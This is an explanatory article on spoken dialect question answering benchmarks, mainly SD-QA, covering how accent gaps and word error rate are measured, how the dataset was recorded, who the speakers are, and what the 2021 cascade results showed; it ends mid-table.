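# Spoken dialect question answering benchmarks: SD-QA and how well speech systems handle accents and dialects

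## What does a spoken dialect question answering benchmark test?

A spoken dialect question answering benchmark tests whether a speech system answers people equally well wherever they come from. Speakers from several places record the same questions, the system answers every recording, and a grader compares each answer with a gold answer that people wrote or marked in advance. The best-known benchmark is *SD-QA*, by Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021), which has recordings from 255 speakers of 24 varieties of five languages.

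Suppose that a woman from Glasgow and a man from Delhi each ask a phone, "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" (The Panthers are an American football team, and the Pro Bowl is the sport's all-star game.) The phone's software transcribes one question correctly, but in the other it writes "Santa's" instead of "Panthers" and searches for the wrong thing. One person gets the right number, and the other gets a wrong number or no answer, although both asked the same question and the system had the same facts available. The speakers are invented, but Google's speech recogniser did make this error when Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) recorded the question for *NoiseQA*. The question comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a large collection of written questions about Wikipedia passages.

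Over many such questions, the difference in a system's score between two accents or varieties is the accent gap.

### Accent and dialect

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that is typical of a region or group. A dialect, or variety, also has its own words and grammar. The two often occur together, but *Everyone has an accent* (Markl and Lai, 2023) points out that many people speak the standard dialect in their home accent, changing only the sounds. For example, a Glaswegian reading a newspaper aloud has a Scottish accent, but the words and grammar are standard English.

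A benchmark can therefore vary accent alone by having every speaker read the same sentence word for word. If speakers may put the question in their own words, as Faisal and colleagues allowed their Arabic speakers to do, the dialect can change too. Ordinary conversation mixes the two. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, analysed a 13-word remark by a speaker from North Carolina that ends "it done changed name". They counted three features of pronunciation typical of African American Vernacular English, such as a dropped consonant at the end of "at", and two of grammar, such as "done" for a completed action.

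Speech researchers have often used the terms "accent" and "dialect" carelessly. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, read 22 papers from 2022 that discuss accent or dialect in speech recognition and found that none explicitly defined either term. Ten of the papers sorted speakers by nationality or region, eight split them into native and non-native, and four grouped them by first language. Other researchers write as if only some people had an accent. Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues (2023), in *HeySQuAD*, a large collection of spoken questions, describe their 12 readers as native English speakers with "no accents". That usually means the accent of the standard variety, but readers have to guess whether the standard is American, British or another, so it is hard to know whose speech the scores apply to. A place name is more informative, though still imprecise. Faisal and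 colleagues, who label their speakers by place, call location a problematic proxy for accent, even among people who grew up in the same town.

### Speech recognition and word error rate

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) mentions everyday uses such as virtual assistants and meeting transcripts, and settings where a wrong transcript can do direct harm, such as healthcare, job interviews and court reporting.

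The usual measure of its quality is the word error rate (WER). A person writes down what the speaker said, and a program counts the changes that separate the machine's transcript from that reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words substituted, D the number dropped, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. A lower word error rate is better.

The question about the Panthers has 11 words. Google's recogniser returned "how many Santa's defense players selected for the Pro Bowl". It replaced "Panthers" with "Santa's", dropped "were" and inserted nothing, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0) / 11, or about 0.18. A transcript that dropped only "were" and "the" would have the same WER, but the question would still be easy to answer.

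### Cascades and speech language models

A system can answer a spoken question in two ways. A cascade first transcribes the speech and then passes the text to a language model. (In the older experiments below, a smaller model picked the answer out of a given passage instead.) A speech language model takes in the audio directly instead of a transcript. In the typical design, as described in *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a speech encoder converts the sound into numerical vectors and an adapter fits those vectors to the language model, which then produces the answer. Supporters of the direct approach argue that transcription loses information and adds delay.

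When a cascade gives a wrong answer, an engineer can check whether the transcript contains "Panthers". A speech language model can answer without producing a transcript, and WER cannot be computed without one. Both designs produce an answer, so a question answering benchmark can test either one by scoring that answer.

### Why a low word error rate is not enough

WER gives every word equal weight, but some words matter much more than others for finding an answer. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by putting typos into written questions and giving them to BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained to mark the answer in a passage. They scored it from 0 to 100 with F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the gold answer. Typos in all the function words (articles, pronouns, conjunctions) lowered the score by 6.7 points, while typos in all the nouns and adjectives lowered it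 by 11.7. This evidence is indirect because typos differ from misrecognised sounds, but it fits what happens with speech.

Speech recognisers have particular trouble with names. In a sample of 100 questions from Wu and colleagues, 44 contained a name or a technical term, and the recogniser got it wrong in 31 of them when a person read the question. Its WER on the whole test set was only 0.27. One question asks in what year a fire razed the Main Building at Notre Dame. The recogniser transcribed "Notre Dame" as "another name" from the human recording. It got the name right from a synthetic voice and made only one error in 14 words, a WER of 0.07, but it replaced "razed" with "raised", which turns a question about a fire into something close to a question about construction.

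A transcript with no wrong words can still cause a failure. Recognisers usually leave out punctuation, which WER does not normally count, and Ravichander and colleagues found that deleting punctuation from written questions alone lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points. They also examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly in writing but not through the speech interface. In 14% of them, the transcript differed from the original only in punctuation. Writing numbers out as words also lowered BERT's score on questions with numerals, from 87.1 to 82.9.

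How much transcription errors lower the score also depends on the model that answers questions from the transcripts. Wu and colleagues gave the same imperfect transcripts to two copies of RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. The copy trained only on clean written questions scored 77.7, while the copy also trained on transcripts with errors scored 90.2, even though the WER was the same for both.

WER is still useful, because better transcripts lead to better answers. When the same researchers replaced their small recogniser with OpenAI's Whisper, WER on the test questions fell from 0.27 to 0.05, and the copy trained on clean text rose from 77.7 to 92.2, close to the 93.7 it reached on written questions. But good transcription doesn't guarantee good responses from the newer design either. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that some speech language models matched Whisper at transcription but did much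 worse than a cascade at responding to spoken requests.

A recogniser can have a low average word error rate (WER) and still be close to useless for some speakers. If nine speakers in ten have a WER of 0.05 and the tenth has a WER of 0.50, the average is 0.095.

### Why the speakers should ask the same questions

Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five places in the United States. They matched the two groups' recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong counts as unusable, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

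The two groups had talked about different things in their interviews, so the Black speakers might have used rarer words or harder sentences. The researchers tested this in three ways. They rebuilt an approximate vocabulary for each recogniser and found that it covered 98 to 99% of the words of both groups. They then checked how well three public language models could predict what the speakers said. The models did slightly better on the Black speakers, whose speech should therefore have been easier to transcribe, if anything. Finally, they searched the interviews for phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and my mother was a", and found 206 matches of five to eight words. On these identical phrases, Apple's recogniser still had a WER of 0.28 for the Black speakers and 0.12 for the white speakers, and Microsoft's, the best of the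 five, had 0.13 and 0.07. Because the words were the same, the remaining differences in speech were mostly in accent, meaning pronunciation and rhythm.

Parallel recordings allow comparison between varieties because speakers of each variety record the same questions. Each question has the same gold answer in every variety, so a difference in score cannot come from one group having asked about harder topics. Researchers can also see which questions a system answers for one speaker but not for another.

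Parallel recordings can still differ in speaker, microphone and room. Ravichander and colleagues had four people read the same 100 questions into a cascade ending in RoBERTa. The score was 74.3 for a Russian woman, 67.5 for a Scottish man, 60.7 for an Indian woman and 34.1 for an Indian man. The two Indian speakers are almost 27 points apart, about twice the gap between the Indian woman and the Russian woman. A study that recorded only one of the two Indian speakers would have reached a very different conclusion about Indian English depending on which one it chose, so a usable benchmark needs several speakers for each variety. The researchers did not control the recording conditions and warn against reading the figures as a comparison of groups.

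Where speakers come from can also distort a comparison. In the audit of commercial recognisers, all the Black speakers came from the eastern United States and all the white speakers from California, so some of the gap could be regional. Koenecke and colleagues doubt that region is the main cause, because WER rose with the number of African American Vernacular English features in a recording. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used the fewest such features, the median WER was 0.20, compared with 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on 13 speakers in Rochester.

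The five products they tested are long out of date, but the pattern has persisted. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) studied home-care conversations between nurses and patients. According to a summary in *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), an article on AI note-taking in nursing, all four recognisers in the home-care study, including Whisper, did significantly worse for Black patients than for white ones.

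### Earlier spoken question sets

Audits of this kind score only the transcript. The other line of work behind today's benchmarks scored answers, but at first did not test for accent. *Spoken SQuAD* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used Google's text-to-speech software to read SQuAD's passages aloud and a speech recogniser to transcribe them, but kept the questions in writing. Five reading systems of the time averaged an F1 score of 74.5 on the original text and 55.4 on the transcripts. The real loss was larger, because the researchers had removed every question whose answer no longer appeared in the transcript. In one passage the recogniser transcribed "area" as "harry". When asked who considers Los Angeles County a separate metropolitan area, one system answered "riverside san bernardino harry" instead of the United States Census Bureau.

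For *ODSQA*, by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), 20 native Chinese speakers recorded both the questions and the passages. The average score of five systems fell from 81.1 on the original text to 63.7 on transcripts of the recordings. The published statistics give the number of speakers by sex but not by region.

*NoiseQA* shifted attention to the question, which is the part a voice assistant's user speaks. It also showed that human speech was harder for systems than synthetic speech. Google's recogniser had a WER of 17% on synthetic speech and 31% on three human readers, and BERT's score fell from 84.7 on written questions to 77.0 with the synthetic voice and 67.1 with the human ones. *HeySQuAD* made the same comparison on a much larger scale, with 76,000 questions read by people and 97,000 read by a machine, and found a smaller gap. RoBERTa, trained on clean text, scored 80.8 on the machine-read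 questions and 77.7 on the human-read ones. A test that uses only a clean synthetic voice will therefore tend to overstate how well a system handles human speech.

Researchers still build on these sets. *LuxSQA* (2026) draws its English data from *HeySQuAD* and adds 300 Luxembourgish questions recorded by two native speakers. It reports the Luxembourgish results separately for each speaker. But two speakers, or the four in *NoiseQA*, are too few to show how well a system handles a region's speech. To measure that, researchers had to record several people in each of many places asking the same questions.

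## How was SD-QA built, and who speaks in it?

Faisal and colleagues at George Mason University took the written questions and gold answers for SD-QA from TyDi QA, which Google researchers had released the year before. They paid people from 24 places to record the questions.

### The written questions

For *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) collected about 204,000 questions in 11 languages, including Finnish, Japanese and Kiswahili. "TyDi" is short for "typologically diverse", meaning that the languages differ widely in word and sentence structure.

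The questions come from people who did not know the answers. Clark and colleagues showed each writer the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a question that the writer was curious about and the snippet did not answer. The snippet only had to prompt the question, so "Apple is a fruit" might lead someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. In *TyDi QA*, a post on Google's research blog, Clark (2020) gives the example of a passage about ice that makes someone wonder who invented popsicles.

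The question writers for SQuAD, the source of several older spoken sets, instead read a passage first and then asked about it. Their questions tend to repeat the passage's words, so a system can find many answers just by matching them. Clark and colleagues measured the difference by counting the words that a question shares with the text right around its answer, ignoring the 100 most common words. The average is 0.38 words for English questions in TyDi QA and 1.52 for XQuAD, a set of SQuAD questions. TyDi QA questions are therefore harder to answer by word matching, and probably closer to what people ask a phone.

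To find the answers, Clark and colleagues ran a Google search limited to Wikipedia in the question's language and kept the top article. An annotator then chose the passage, roughly a paragraph, that answered the question, or marked that there was none. The annotator also marked a minimal answer, the shortest text in the passage that answers the question satisfactorily. Ideally this is one to three words long, and for some questions it is "yes" or "no". For "What are the types of matter?" the minimal answer is "solid, liquid, gas, and plasma". Definitions are longer, as in the Kiswahili question Faisal and colleagues use to illustrate SD-QA, "Teolojia ya dogma ni nini?" ("What is dogmatic theology?"), whose minimal answer is a 14-word explanation of the word "dogma".

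Of the 1,031 English questions that became SD-QA's test set, 50% have an answer passage in the article and 42% have a minimal answer. For the others, the correct response is "no answer", which a system may give even after mishearing the question completely.

The annotators had to score at least 90% on a training task, which they repeated during the project. Clark and colleagues asked trained linguists to check 200 Finnish and Russian questions. The linguists agreed with 93% of the minimal answers but only 85% of the "no answer" labels; in the other 15%, the annotator had overlooked an answer. Neither language is in SD-QA, so this check is indirect evidence about the quality of its gold answers. A second group verified the questions and minimal answers in every language except Finnish and Kiswahili, so the Kiswahili answers may be somewhat less reliable than the rest.

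### Why the questions are not translations

Clark and colleagues decided against translating one set of English questions, which would have given every language the same test, because translators tend to carry over the original word order and write more formally than people normally do. Translated questions also reflect the interests of the people who first asked them. For example, one Bengali writer asked what sapodilla tastes like, and an English collection is unlikely to mention that fruit. Faisal and colleagues give the same reasons for building on TyDi QA.

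Each language has its own questions and annotators and a Wikipedia of a different size, so Clark and colleagues warn against comparing scores across languages. The same restriction applies to SD-QA. Its recordings use the same questions for every dialect of a language, so a researcher can compare Kenyan with Tanzanian Kiswahili, but a higher score for Korean than for Kiswahili could simply mean that the Korean questions were easier.

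Clark and colleagues included a small amount of English in the original collection to help developers debug their software, but left it out of their averages because other benchmarks already covered it well. SD-QA, however, includes more varieties of English than of any other language.

### Five languages and 24 varieties

Faisal and colleagues chose five of the eleven languages because they differ from one another and each varies internally. English and Arabic have far more varieties than the others because recordings in those languages were easier and cheaper to get. The speaker totals in the table are sums of the numbers Faisal and colleagues list for each variety. The share of questions with an answer passage comes from Clark and colleagues.

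| Language | Where the speakers live | Test questions | With an answer passage | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Australia, northern India, southern India, Ireland, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Scotland, South Africa, south-eastern United States | 1,031 | 50% | 102 |
| Arabic | Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia | 1,380 | 76% | 72 |
| Bengali | Dhaka (Bangladesh), Kolkata (India) | 328 | 38% | 31 |
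| Kiswahili | Nairobi area (Kenya), Dar es Salaam area (Tanzania) | about 2,300 | 24% | 31 |
| Korean | Seoul, Gyeongsang province in the south-east | 1,697 | 26% | 20 |

The eleven English varieties include Scotland and Ireland but not England, and the only American speakers come from the south-east.

The speaker counts in the table add up to 256, one more than the published total of 255. The number of recordings is less certain. Faisal and colleagues report more than 68,000, but their counts for the individual varieties add up to only about 50,900. An earlier draft on the authors' website already gave the 68,000 figure, though it lists 22 varieties and 245 speakers and has no Korean. The lower number is the safer estimate of how many recordings researchers actually score.

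### Recording the questions

Faisal and colleagues recruited the speakers through subcontractors. Appen, a company that supplies data for AI development, handled most of the recording and the quality checks. Speakers had to be native speakers who had grown up in the region and still lived there. They earned at least $15 an hour. Each recorded at most 300 questions, which took no more than 40 minutes.

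For Bengali and Kiswahili, the speakers used LIG-Aikuma, a phone app for collecting speech in languages with few recordings. The app displayed one question at a time. The speaker read it silently, then said it aloud as if asking a friend or a voice assistant. Reading silently first should make the delivery less flat and halting. But at a pace of 300 questions in 40 minutes, a speaker had eight seconds for each. Recordings in the part of SD-QA that Chen and colleagues later used for VoiceBench last 4.7 seconds on average, which would leave little more than three seconds to read the next question.

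The quality checks covered only whether the speaker had asked the right question, and nobody judged the accents. That was sensible, because a checker with a fixed idea of how Nigerians sound might have rejected Nigerian speakers who didn't match it.

### One question in eleven voices

Chen and colleagues mention "How many people live in Dallas?" as one of SD-QA's questions. Someone typed it after seeing a snippet of Wikipedia, and an annotator looked for the figure in a Wikipedia article. An Australian, a Scot, a Nigerian and speakers of the other English varieties then recorded it. A perfect speech recogniser would transcribe every recording identically. The gold answer is also the same for every speaker, and it remains the figure in the old article even if Dallas has grown since. If a system finds that figure for the Scot but searches for "Dulles" when the Nigerian asks, the cause must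 be the voice or the recording, since the wording is the same.

Judging from the published counts, each question seems to have been recorded once per variety. Ten of the eleven English varieties have exactly 1,031 test recordings, and the speakers of each variety split the questions, taking about 170 to 260 each. Comparing Scotland and Nigeria on the Dallas question therefore means comparing two people. Only an average over many questions includes the other speakers, and even then each speaker has recorded a different part of the test.

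Kenya is the only English variety with missing questions. It has 984 of the 1,031 test questions and 972 of the 1,000 development questions. A comparison that includes Kenya should use only the questions Kenya has for every variety. Faisal and colleagues seem to have done this in their breakdowns of the development set, where each English variety has 972 recordings.

### Reading in English, rephrasing in Arabic

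The English speakers read each question aloud as written. A Scot who might normally say "How many folk stay in Dallas?" would still read the "people" and "live" in the written question. SD-QA's English part therefore varies accent much more than dialect, despite the "dialectal" in the benchmark's full name.

The same limit applies to the other languages in which speakers read from the screen. Bengali speakers in Dhaka call water "pani" and those in Kolkata call it "jol", but a speaker from Dhaka will say "jol" when reading a question that contains it. Reading aloud preserves differences in pronunciation better than differences in vocabulary. Korean speakers from Gyeongsang, in the south-east, still use high and low pitch to tell some words apart, which Seoul speakers no longer do, and they can keep that pitch when reading a standard sentence.

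Arabic needed a different procedure because the written questions are in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of books, news and education. Faisal and colleagues point out that nobody speaks it natively. In everyday life people use their region's Arabic, which can differ from the standard in sounds, words and grammar. Reading the questions aloud would have produced seven sets of formal speech, so Faisal and colleagues asked the Arabic speakers to read each question and then record it in their own variety, rephrasing it as they saw fit.

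This makes the Arabic recordings closer to what people would say to a phone, but it also makes a performance gap between two Arabic varieties harder to interpret. An Egyptian and a Moroccan may use different words to ask a question with the same gold answer, so if the system fails for one of them, the cause could be pronunciation or vocabulary. Word error rate (WER) also becomes a doubtful measure. If a speaker replaces a standard word with a local one and the recogniser transcribes it correctly, a comparison with the original written question still counts an error.

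Speakers may also have rephrased to different degrees. Faisal and colleagues suspect that seeing the standard text influenced speakers of some varieties more than others. After reading a sentence in Modern Standard Arabic, a speaker may change one word or the whole sentence. The seven Arabic sets therefore probably contain different amounts of dialect, and a researcher would have to listen to the recordings to find out how much.

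### Read speech

Faisal and colleagues would have preferred to use real voice assistant requests, but they had no access to any. They acknowledge that read speech differs from spontaneous speech, especially in speed and prosody (rhythm and melody). People who make up a question as they speak are also more likely to hesitate, start again and search for words than people who are reading. SD-QA's recordings are therefore likely to be easier for a system than the same person's everyday requests. It is unclear whether this helps all varieties equally, because someone who speaks English every day but seldom reads it aloud might be less fluent when reading.

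### The development and test sets

SD-QA has two sets of recordings, a development set for trying out and adjusting systems and a test set for the final measurement. Faisal and colleagues used the questions from TyDi QA's development set for SD-QA's test set, and randomly sampled the questions for SD-QA's development set from TyDi QA's training data. The remaining training data can be used to train a question answering system on text, but SD-QA has no recordings for training.

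SD-QA's test answers are more reliable than its development answers. The test questions come from TyDi QA's development set, where three annotators marked each question. The development questions come from TyDi QA's training set, where one annotator marked each question.

No speaker appears in both the development and test sets, so developers can't tune a system to the voices it will be tested on. But a variety's score can also change between the sets just because the speakers are different.

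### Who the speakers are

Each English variety has between four and six speakers in each set.

| English variety | Development set (men, women) | Test set (men, women) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4 (2, 2) | 5 (1, 4) |
| Northern India | 4 (3, 1) | 4 (not given) |
| Southern India | 5 (4, 1) | 4 (4, 0) |
| Ireland | 4 (2, 2) | 5 (0, 5) |
| Kenya | 4 (4, 0) | 4 (2, 2) |
| New Zealand | 6 (3, 3) | 5 (3, 2) |
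| Nigeria | 5 (3, 2) | 6 (2, 4) |
| Philippines | 4 (2, 2) | 4 (1, 3) |
| Scotland | 4 (2, 2) | 5 (1, 4) |
| South Africa | 5 (3, 2) | 6 (1, 5) |
| South-eastern United States | 4 (2, 2) | 5 (2, 3) |

Faisal and colleagues describe almost all varieties as balanced by gender. That is fair for most of the English development set, but in the test set women outnumber men 32 to 17 among the speakers whose gender the table gives, and all five Irish speakers are women. In the development set, Google's recogniser had a WER about three points lower for Scottish women than for Scottish men. A test-set comparison between the Irish and another group could therefore reflect gender as well as accent.

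The figures for southern India contradict each other. The speaker list has four men and one woman in the development set, but a separate breakdown attributes 867 of the 972 recordings to women. One woman cannot have made 867 recordings if nobody made more than 300. The columns for men and women were probably swapped, and the four men in the test set may be women.

The number of speakers varies more outside English. In the Bengali test set, 11 people from Dhaka recorded 328 questions, while one man and one woman from Kolkata recorded 326. In Kenyan Kiswahili, women made nearly all the recordings in the development set, but seven of the nine speakers in the test set are men. A difference in Kenyan scores between the two sets may therefore partly reflect the change from mostly female to mostly male voices.

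Speakers' ages also vary by dialect. All the Kenyan speakers of English and all the Jordanian speakers of Arabic are between 18 and 30. In the South African development set, speakers aged 31 to 45 made 892 of the 972 recordings, so comparing Kenyan and South African scores also means comparing younger speakers with mostly middle-aged ones. The development set has no speakers over 59. Some age groups within a dialect contain only one person. The three Bahraini speakers in the development set are each in a different age group, and the score for Bahrainis aged 31 to 45 comes from one speaker who recorded 168 questions.

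### Place and first language

Faisal and colleagues recorded where the speakers live and asked which other languages they speak, so that later researchers could consider more than location.

This information matters most where English is usually a second language. Faisal and colleagues note that although English is an official language in India and Kenya, people there are more likely to have another native language. This seems to conflict with their statement that every speaker was a native speaker of the language recorded. Some of the Kiswahili speakers also reported a different native language, such as Kikuyu or Chidigo. "Kenyan English" in SD-QA may therefore include both people who grew up with English and people who learned it at school, and their first languages may affect their pronunciation in different ways. With four speakers in a set, one or two people can determine which kind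 of Kenyan English is scored.

The labels for India are broader still. Faisal and colleagues put the English-speaking population of northern India at about 155 million, and each set has four speakers from the region. They weight their average across the English varieties by these population figures. The figure is 178 million for Nigeria and 4.9 million for New Zealand, so the score of the six Nigerians in the test set counts about 36 times as much as that of the five New Zealanders.

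## What did SD-QA's first results show?

In 2021 Faisal and colleagues used SD-QA to test a cascade of Google's speech recogniser and a multilingual version of BERT. Recognition errors made the answers worse in almost every variety, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the language, from about a tenth of the system's score in English to about a quarter in Kiswahili. Varieties of the same language usually differed by only a few points. The software is long out of date, so these figures are a baseline for later systems.

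### The 2021 cascade

Faisal and colleagues trained one multilingual BERT model for all the languages, using only written questions, then tested it on Google's transcripts of the spoken questions. For each question, the model received the passages of a Wikipedia article and had to select the one containing the answer, or none. It also had to give the minimal answer, if there was one. They also tested the model on the original written questions to see how it would score with a perfect speech recogniser.

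The cascade received the right article with each question, so it didn't have to search for one. If the recogniser turned "How many people live in Dallas?" into a question about Dulles, BERT still received the article chosen for the Dallas question and might still select the population figure. In real use on a phone, the same transcript would also be the search query, so the mistake would probably lead to the wrong page. The 2021 scores therefore probably understate how much recognition errors affect users.

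### Word error rates

The table gives averages over the varieties of each language, with WER in percent. F1 is for minimal answers, first with the written question and then with the transcript. The English figures use the recogniser that Google offered for each country.

| Language | Dev. WER | Dev. F1, written | Dev. F1, spoken | Test WER | Test F1, written | Test F1, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
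| English | 11.4 | 37.3 | 33.3 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 33.5 |
| Korean | 26.3 | 39.1 | 36.5 | 26.3 | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| Bengali | 27.6 | 47.7 | 48.4 | 31.6 | 47.9 | 46.5 |
| Arabic | 36.4 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 38.7 | 66.4 | 62.0 |
| Kiswahili | 37.5 | 57.1 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 |

The widest gap in WER between varieties of one language on the development set was in Kiswahili, with 32.6 for Kenya and 42.3 for Tanzania. These figures are from the final paper's tables. Its text still has 37.9 and 49.1, which come from an earlier draft. Kenya's lower WER is surprising, because standard Kiswahili derives from a variety spoken on Zanzibar and the Tanzanian mainland. Among the Kenyans, those aged 18 to 30 had a WER of 47.7, worse than the Tanzanian average, while the two older groups had 27.0 and 30.2. The youngest group made exactly 300 recordings, the most any one speaker made, so it is probably a single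 person.

Northern Indian English is a similar case. Google's US recogniser had a WER of 18.2 for speakers aged 18 to 30 and 8.6 for those aged 31 to 45. That gap of almost ten points is based on only four people, but it is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the eleven English varieties. The WER for the one woman in the group was 8.6, slightly better than the average for the south-eastern United States.

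With so few speakers, the order of the varieties can change between the development and test sets. Faisal and colleagues describe Algerian Arabic as particularly challenging because it had the highest WER of the seven Arabic varieties on the development set, 38.4. On the test set it had the lowest, 37.8, and Egyptian Arabic had the highest. The two Bengali varieties also switched order, as did the two Korean ones. The gap between Kenya and Tanzania is more believable because it was about as wide on the test set (36.6 and 44.7), which had different speakers.

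### General and localised recognisers

Google's service has separate recognisers for particular countries' English. Faisal and colleagues call these recognisers localised, though they had no access to the training data and relied on Google's description. They transcribed all the English recordings with the general US recogniser, and also transcribed each variety from outside the United States with its localised recogniser.

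The table shows the development results. In the published table, the US recogniser's WERs for Ireland, New Zealand and Nigeria seem to be shifted by one column, so the values here for those three are based on the paper's breakdown by gender.

| English variety | WER, US recogniser | WER, localised | F1, US recogniser | F1, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-eastern United States | 9.0 | – | 34.6 | – |
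| New Zealand | 9.4 | 8.7 | 34.9 | 34.0 |
| Ireland | 9.7 | 9.8 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Australia | 10.9 | 10.4 | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| Scotland | 11.2 | 9.3 | 33.8 | 34.8 |
| South Africa | 11.6 | 8.7 | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Philippines | 12.7 | 12.3 | 33.5 | 30.9 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| Northern India | 14.0 | 17.3 | 32.8 | 30.0 |
| Southern India | 14.3 | 17.3 | 32.3 | 31.0 |
| Nigeria | 14.6 | 11.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 |

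With the US recogniser, the American speakers had the lowest word error rate (8.97%) and the Nigerians the highest. Localised recognisers helped most in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya, where they cut errors by about a fifth to a quarter. With localised recognisers, the New Zealand and South African speakers had slightly lower error rates than the Americans.

In India the localised recogniser did worse than the American one. WER also rose on the test set, from 10.1 to 13.3 for northern India and from 11.7 to 16.5 for southern India. Because of these losses, localisation lowered the average WER over all eleven varieties only slightly. Faisal and colleagues report averages of 12.17 for the US recogniser and 11.35 for the localised ones, but correcting the three misplaced figures lowers the US average to about 11.9. Localisation also slightly improved their fairness score for the recognisers,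 but the gain is much smaller in their tables than in their text.

A later test of Indian English found the opposite. For *Svarah*, Javed, Joshi and colleagues (2023) recorded 117 people from 65 districts of India, mostly speaking freely instead of reading. On these recordings, Google's Indian recogniser had a WER of 20.7 and its US recogniser had 30.0. Microsoft's Indian and US versions were almost equal, at 21.3 and 20.9. It's hard to tell why the order reversed, because the speakers and the kind of speech differed from SD-QA's and Google may have changed its software in the meantime. A recogniser labelled for a country may not suit that country's speakers.

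The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper had the lowest WER in *Svarah*, 7.2, without any setting for India. Javed and colleagues suggest that the variety of speech in its training data made it more robust to accents. But its WER ranged from 4.5 for native speakers of Maithili to 11.6 for native speakers of Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. SD-QA divides the country only into north and south, which is too coarse to show such differences.

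Better recognisers have not reliably closed the gaps between accents either. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compares 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. For each set, it tracks the gap in word error rate between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

### From transcripts to answers

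In English, the F1 score for minimal answers fell from 37.3 with written questions to an average of 33.3 with speech recognisers' transcripts. The average was the same for the US recogniser and the localised ones because gains in some regions offset losses in others. Localisation raised the score by 2.7 points for South African speakers and lowered it by 2.8 for speakers from northern India.

Localised recognisers roughly doubled the gap in answer scores between the best and worst varieties without raising the average. The gap was 2.6 points with the US recogniser and 5.7 points with the localised ones, from 35.7 for Australia to 30.0 for northern India. Faisal and colleagues report the localised gap as 4.8 points, which is the difference between Australia and the Philippines.

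Passage selection scores fell less. In English they dropped from 53.4 to 51.0 with the US recogniser and 51.7 with the localised ones, and in Arabic from 65.0 to 64.2. A model can often find the right paragraph from the topic alone, but marking the exact answer also depends on what the speaker asked about it. A transcript that keeps "Dallas" but loses "how many people" may still lead to the right paragraph but be useless for finding the exact answer.

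A lower WER sometimes came with worse answers. The Philippine recogniser made slightly fewer errors than the American one, but the F1 score for minimal answers dropped from 33.5 to 30.9. Across the whole English test set, the localised recognisers had a lower WER (9.7 against 10.2) but a slightly lower F1 (33.5 against 33.7).

Kiswahili had by far the largest loss. Its minimal-answer score fell by almost 14 points on the development set and almost 19 on the test set. The main problem was that the recogniser handled Kiswahili badly for speakers from both Kenya and Tanzania. Tanzania's WER was almost ten points higher than Kenya's on the development set, but its F1 was only 1.8 points lower (42.3 against 44.1). Even with transcripts as good as the Kenyans', the Tanzanians would probably have scored far below the 57.1 that the system reached with written questions.

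Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on SD-QA, later tested other models on its transcripts as part of *DIALECTBENCH*, a collection of tests for language varieties. They too found no large gaps between the varieties of a language. They add that the scores mainly reflect how well a model copes with accents and transcription errors, and are weak evidence about dialect more broadly. This fits how most speakers made the recordings, by reading a standard sentence aloud.

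### Why Bengali and Arabic look odd

The system answered Bengali questions slightly better from speech recognition transcripts than from the written questions, even though the recogniser got more than a quarter of the words wrong. On the development set, F1 for minimal answers rose from 47.7 with the written questions to 47.9 with transcripts of speakers from Dhaka and 48.8 with transcripts of speakers from Kolkata. Faisal and colleagues left the cause for later study.

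The higher score is most likely due to chance. A misheard word can change which phrase the model marks, and sometimes the new phrase happens to be right. The development set has only 427 Bengali questions, so a handful of these answers can raise the score by a point. The errors didn't improve results elsewhere. Passage selection got slightly worse on the same recordings, and on the test set the minimal answer score fell from 47.9 to 47.2 for Dhaka and 45.8 for Kolkata.

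In Arabic, the varieties with the lowest WER did not reliably get the best answers. Faisal and colleagues think this may be because speakers rephrased the written questions to different degrees. A heavily rephrased question can have a high WER and still produce a transcript that BERT can use.

The Arabic varieties' scores were also too close for their order to mean much. Six of the seven had a development WER between 35.6 and 36.5, and each had only three or four speakers. On the test set, F1 for minimal answers ranged only from 61.1 to 62.4.

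The Algerian result may also contain a misprint. Algeria had the highest WER on the development set, yet its published F1 for minimal answers is 51.3, the same as the score for the written questions and 3.7 points above the next-highest variety. That figure doesn't fit the published correlation between WER and F1, but a score between Saudi Arabia's 46.3 and Tunisia's 46.7 would match it exactly. In that case, the true Arabic average would be about 46.2 instead of 46.9, and recognition errors would have lowered F1 for Arabic speakers by about five points.

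### Does a lower WER lead to better answers?

Faisal and colleagues examined this question in two ways and got results that seem to conflict. They first calculated Spearman's rank correlation within each language, which compares the varieties' order by WER with their order by F1. A value of −1 means that one order is the exact reverse of the other, so the variety with the lowest WER has the highest F1. A value near 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

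| Language | Varieties | Passage selection | Minimal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
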